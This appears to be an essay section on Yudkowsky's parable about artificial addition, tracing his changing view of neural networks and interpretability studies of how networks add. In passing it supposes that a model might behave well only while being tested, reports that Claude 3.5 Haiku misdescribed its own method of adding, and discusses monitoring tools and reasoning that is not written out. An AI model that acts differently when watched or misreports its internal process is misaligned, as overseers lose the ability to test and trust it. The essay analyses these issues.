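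Yudkowsky also claims more in the parable than the defence allows. He gives the plan to read the Web as an example of a clever idea that seems as if it might work, and continues: "And yet somehow the clever ideas never work." He presents this as a lesson for real AI, drawn from its history. A year later, in *Failure By Affective Analogy*, he was even stricter: "If you know that your AI design will work, then it might work." In both passages he treats understanding as a condition for building a machine that does its job, and on that point he was wrong.

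Some people have suggested that Yudkowsky privately saw the potential of neural networks and kept quiet to avoid speeding up a dangerous technology. He has described such a dilemma himself, in which revealing a true theory of how to build AGI would do harm and arguing from a false one would be worthless. Turner replied that silence would have served this purpose better than years of disparaging remarks. Yudkowsky could also have published a cryptographic hash of his prediction, which would have kept the text secret until he released it and then proved that he had written it earlier. Without that kind of proof, nobody can credit him with a secret forecast.

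### Capability and safety

A better defence of Yudkowsky comes from what he wrote about safety, meaning whether a system reliably does what its makers and users intend. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the conversation that opens *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*. A man tells Yudkowsky that neural networks are wonderful because they solve problems and nobody has any idea how. Yudkowsky does not deny that they solve problems, but replies that not knowing how your own AI works is a bad thing, not a selling point. When the man says that they will have to build AI without understanding it, Yudkowsky answers that even if they could, they would have no grounds to expect anything good from it, and that for all they knew it would "go out and slaughter orphans".

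He made the point more soberly in a 2008 essay on AI and global risk. Neural networks had grown more powerful through decades of slow tweaking, he wrote, but their users could not see how they reached their decisions, and their inventors had not been thinking about the long-term problem of making AI safe. His nightmare was a world with mature, powerful and publicly available techniques for building AI that could not be used to build safe AI. He compared this to the Y2K problem, in which programmers saved space by storing years as two digits and left others with an expensive repair. This fairly accurately describes what worries many safety researchers now. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its new model GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

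In these years Yudkowsky claimed both that an AI nobody understands would probably not work and that it would be dangerous if it did. The two claims are easy to confuse because both are about builders not understanding their AI. *Failure By Affective Analogy* separates them by asking builders to hold themselves to a higher standard of proof for making an AI safe than for making it work at all.

*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* contains both. Besides the warning about orphans, it lists five ways of trying to build AI without understanding intelligence. The first is to buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural network algorithms on it. Yudkowsky conceded that two other approaches, copying a brain and evolving an AI, would eventually work, but he didn't concede this about neural networks. He doesn't say that they must fail, though a reader in 2008 would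 hardly have concluded that they were the best bet.

The parable contains only the claim about capability. The worst outcome in it is an error message, and when Yudkowsky warns builders that they will shoot themselves in the foot, he means that their plans will fail. A reader who takes *Artificial Addition* as a warning about unsafe AI is getting that argument from his other work.

### How Yudkowsky's view changed

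OpenAI's GPT-3 had been writing passable essays for more than a year when Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, published a long online conversation in late 2021. Ngo asked whether GPT-3's success counted against Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky said it was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, who had made something like an advance prediction of it. But Yudkowsky didn't believe that you could simply extend the design to 3 × 10^14 connections, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had, and get human-level performance. His own ideas about how to reach AGI were not "Stack More Layers", the slang for making networks bigger.

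Ngo then asked about a future GPT that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky thought this possible, but said that a model that had found its points on the internet would be like a person with a very good memory and a little talent for paraphrase, which would not enable it to do science. He expected a scaled-up GPT to talk better but not to make discoveries. The 3-SAT algorithm is the kind of discovery he meant. In his favour, he was speaking of a plain GPT, and the companies have since added a lot of reinforcement learning.

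In early 2023, Yudkowsky still thought the methods behind ChatGPT were too unreliable to contribute much to the economy, according to *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a reply to one of his podcast interviews. He added that with so much money going into AI, someone might stumble on something that worked really well, which would end the world shortly afterwards. The freelance results suggest that he underestimated the methods.

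Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he used to say more transformer layers would not be enough for AGI, and that GPT-4 had already gone further than he had expected such methods to go. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. In his TED talk that year, he described modern AI as "giant, inscrutable matrices" of numbers, which people nudge towards better performance until they inexplicably start working. His wild guess was that building something smarter than humanity would take zero to two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer.

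Nobody seems to know when Yudkowsky changed his mind. In *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?*, Bouchard (2023) compared Yudkowsky's TED talk with his 2008 remarks and asked readers for help. One reader had heard from a former employee of Yudkowsky's institute that AlphaGo's victories in 2016 surprised him. Bouchard also remembered Yudkowsky saying on Facebook, some time after 2014, that symbolic AI was the likelier route, but withdrew this as unreliable after looking up the old comments in January 2026.

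The episode has damaged Yudkowsky's reputation as a forecaster. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* describes reading through old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and coming away thinking that his record was worse than expected.

Yudkowsky's conclusions about danger have hardly changed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares argue that companies grow modern AI rather than craft it. Engineers design the training process, but they do not choose or understand the network it produces. He and Soares see this as a reason to expect that a superhuman AI would have goals nobody intended and would kill everyone. One commenter complained that people in Yudkowsky's circle have gone from "we don't know how neural networks work, so they can't work" to "we don't know how they work, so we can't trust them".

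Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for Asterisk Magazine, found it suspicious that the story had stayed the same even though the technology had changed completely. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of human values, and she thought this might count against the book's argument. Duncan Sabien, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, replied that the argument had never depended much on the kind of AI. You can predict that a strong chess program will beat you without being able to predict its moves. He thought deep learning made matters worse, since safety would be hard even for a machine whose builders understood every part of it.

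Sabien's reply works only if the danger doesn't depend on how the machine is made. The chess comparison doesn't show that, because it is based on the assumption that the AI is our opponent. But Collier's suspicion doesn't settle the matter either. Yudkowsky was wrong about capability largely because builders could try things, measure the results and keep what worked. That method is less reliable for safety, because builders notice when a model can't add, but they may release a model that behaves well only while they are testing it.

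## What do neural networks that learned to add show?

One speaker in the parable promises programs that will do arithmetic "without we, our creators, ever understanding how". Yudkowsky meant it as a joke, but neural networks have since learned to add without anybody knowing how they did it, and researchers have looked inside several of them to find out. The researchers were studying the networks, so any verdict on *Artificial Addition* is an inference from their results. The speaker was right that programs could add before their creators understood how, but wrong that their creators would never understand.

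### From memorising to adding

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a very small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means dividing their sum by 113 and keeping the remainder. So 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. The researchers gave the network 30 percent of them with their answers and tested it on the rest. They presented each number as an arbitrary label, with nothing to show that 56 comes after 55, which is how the parable's philosophers think a computer should store "thirty-seven".

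The network soon got every training sum right but most others wrong, so at first it had in effect built a lookup table, like the parable's calculator. After about 10,000 passes through the same examples, it got nearly all of those other sums right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

| Passes through the examples | Inside the network | What a tester sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the examples | Success on the examples, failure on most other sums |
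| 1,400 to 9,400 | A general method gradually takes over | No change |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade away | Sudden success on the other sums |

For 8,000 passes, checking only the network's answers would have revealed no progress. Nanda and colleagues could detect the progress because they had already worked out the method the finished network used. They went back to earlier versions of the network, removed the components this method uses, and measured how much worse each version did on its training examples.

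The change probably came from weight decay, a setting that slightly weakens every connection at each step of training. The general method needs less connection strength than thousands of memorised answers, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never learned the general method. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this account also correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has found the general method goes back to memorising.

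An early reader of the parable had also wondered how a brain with about 10^12 connections manages to favour simple explanations, which the reader said a learning machine must do to cope with new cases. These networks learned addition without being told what it is, but the people training them had to know how to discourage memorising.

### Ten o'clock plus five hours

Modular addition is what people do with clocks. Five hours after ten o'clock it is three, because the count starts again at twelve. The network does the same with angles. On an ordinary clock face every hour takes up 30°, so ten o'clock is at 300° and five hours are a turn of 150°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them with two formulas from school trigonometry:

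- cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = (0.5 × −0.866) − (−0.866 × 0.5) = 0
- sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−0.866 × −0.866) + (0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1

The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90°, which is three o'clock. The network then scores each candidate answer c with cos(a + b − c), which is highest, at 1, when c is correct.

This is not yet reliable on a single clock with 113 hours, because neighbouring hours are only 3.2° apart and an answer that is one hour off still scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five clocks, whose hands move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 of these 3.2° steps per hour. If the clocks count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total, 1 on each clock, while an answer one hour off scores about −2.

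Nobody programmed the network to use trigonometry, and few people would think of using it to add whole numbers. But the evidence for this account is unusually good. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five clocks, the network's error rose sharply. When they kept the five and deleted everything else, the error fell by 70 percent, so the rest had been increasing the error overall.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the change in this network a transition "from rote memorization to principled understanding". That fairly describes the difference between the two methods, though the principle covers only 113 labels. The researchers fixed the size of the addition table beforehand and the network filled in the missing entries, so it can't take 200 + 200 as input. Different networks can also find different principles. *Clustering and Alignment*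 (2024) describes a second method for the same task, which researchers have named "Pizza" to go with "Clock".

### Numbers on a helix

The small network was trained only on addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the clock method in three older language models trained on ordinary text. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0 percent.

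All three models place a number on a line, according to its size, and on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. A number's position on the circle that repeats every 10 depends only on its last digit. On that circle, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Adding these angles gives 540°, which is the same position as 180° because a full turn is 360°. That is the position of 5, the last digit of the sum, 95.

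A pattern inside a model may have no effect on its answers, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix. They gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal state for that number with the state that the helix formula predicts for the right one. At best, this was 86 percent as effective at restoring the right answer as copying in the model's real state for the right number. A formula with as many terms but no circles was only 37 percent as effective. The researchers suspect that models use circles because their representation of a number's size is too noisy for exact sums.

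Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step in GPT-J that turns the helices of two numbers into the helix of their sum. The middle layers bring the two helices together, and somewhat later layers contain the helix of the sum. They suspect that the model again uses trigonometric formulas to get from one to the other. Other researchers they cite think such models have no definite algorithm for arithmetic, only a collection of rules of thumb in particular neurons. Their account is fullest for GPT-J, which got almost a fifth of the sums wrong, and the helix seems to matter less in Llama, the most accurate of the three models.

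### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable imitation of the model from 30 million "features", each of which responds to something fairly specific, such as a number ending in 9. They traced which features drive which others, and checked the result by suppressing those features in the real model.

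When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it works along two paths at once:

- One path estimates the size. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and gets "near 92".
- The other finds the last digit. A number that ends in 6 plus a number that ends in 9 gives a number that ends in 5.

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Haiku doesn't need to carry a 1, because the estimate determines the tens digit. The trick works as long as the estimate is off by less than five.

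The second path uses a lookup table of single-digit sums, like the one children learn in school. The parable makes fun of lookup tables, but the model also applies this one where no sum is written, which the parable's calculators could not do. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for "6 plus 9" was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of the journal Polymer. The volume number was 36, and the year before the first volume was 1959, so the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998.

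The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced how it reached 95 in this longer conversation and found the same two paths as before. Haiku was right that it had added the ones, 6 and 9, but wrong that it had carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions but learned to add through the adjustment of its connections, and nothing in training forces the description to match the method.

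One reader compared the people in the parable to native speakers who choose correctly between "I" and "me" but can't state the rule. Haiku is more like a speaker who recites the rule from a textbook but talks by ear, since it can state a good theory of addition but doesn't follow it.

Another early commenter asked whether an AI might end up like the parable's philosophers. Arithmetic is so basic to digital circuits, the commenter thought, that a mind built on them might not know how it adds unless a computer scientist told it. This was a good guess, although the reason turned out to be slightly different. The circuits that run a language model add perfectly, but the model can't pass them a sum directly from its text. To add 36 and 59, the chip performs billions of exact additions and multiplications, which together carry out a separate method that the model has learned. GPT-J's method often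 gives the wrong answer.

### Past one hundred

Networks that learned to add can have a limit, as the parable's calculator does, but beyond it they give a wrong answer instead of "Error: Outrange". Even GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, where three-digit numbers begin.

Networks may have such limits because they don't learn a single rule for all columns. *Clustering and Alignment* reports that Quirke and Barez found that transformers split a long sum into a separate stream for each digit and use different methods in different positions. Unlike a binary adder, which applies the same rule in every column, a network with a separate method for each of twenty columns has no method for the twenty-first.

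McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, suspected that transformers have more trouble lining up digits than adding them. A transformer reads a sum as one row of symbols and easily loses track of which digits belong together. People avoid this by writing the numbers in columns. The researchers therefore gave each digit a marker for its place in its number, so that both units digits share one marker, both tens digits share the next, and so on. They also wrote the numbers backwards, with the units first. During training, they started numbering the markers at a random point between 1 and 100, so that the network practised with markers that short numbers would otherwise never reach.

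Each network trained for one day on a single graphics chip, using 20 million sums of numbers up to 20 digits long. The researchers counted an answer as right only if every digit was right. The best networks reached 99 percent accuracy on numbers up to 100 digits long, and some could handle 120 digits, six times the length they had trained on. The previous record was two and a half times the training length. That result was also unreliable, because networks with the same design but different random starting points ranged from nearly perfect at 100 digits to complete failure at 90.

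These small networks did little besides arithmetic, and their 2024 scores don't indicate how well current language models can add unaided. A model with access to a code interpreter can also use an ordinary adder for long sums. The markers extend the range of sums a network can handle, but the range is still limited because a network can't use a marker it wasn't trained on.

Of these experiments, this one supports Yudkowsky most. Ordinary transformers had not learned long addition well from several million examples. People had to supply a piece of knowledge about addition, that digits in the same place belong together, before the models improved.

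### What the creators understand

The clock network counts against Yudkowsky's claim that the insight has to come first. Its builders knew how to add, but they didn't design its method and had to discover it afterwards. But Yudkowsky was right that numbers need an inner structure. The clock network received numbers only as bare labels and learned a structure for them. Haiku also breaks numbers down into a size and a last digit, and GPT-J into a line and several circles.

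The speaker who said that nobody would ever understand such programs was too pessimistic, at least about the smallest of them. But Nanda and colleagues recognised the cosines because mathematicians had worked out trigonometry long before. The people in the parable, who don't even have Peano arithmetic, could have trained the same network and studied its connections for years without recognising clock arithmetic in them. In these experiments, researchers found familiar mathematics in a network, which is easier than getting a new insight from one. Anyone who hopes to learn what intelligence is by taking a language model apart would need a new insight.

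Large models are also much harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they thought even their best cases captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic wrote in its summary of this research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, that the strategies models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers", nearly the same words that the parable's speaker used.

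Some of the people who did this work have since changed their priorities. In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to making AGI go well. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had long aimed for a complete account of the mechanisms inside a model, which has proved difficult, and it now gives more weight to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. One reason for the urgency is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less from reading what it writes.

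Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal activity into plain language. The translation starts from the activity itself, whereas asking Haiku how it adds draws on what people usually say about addition. The company already uses such tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Cammarata is more optimistic. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks tangle unrelated concepts together. He believes people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of connections. He calls this a working hypothesis, and it may well be right about neurons. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe what thousands of GPT-J's neurons respond to and still could not find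 the step that does the addition.
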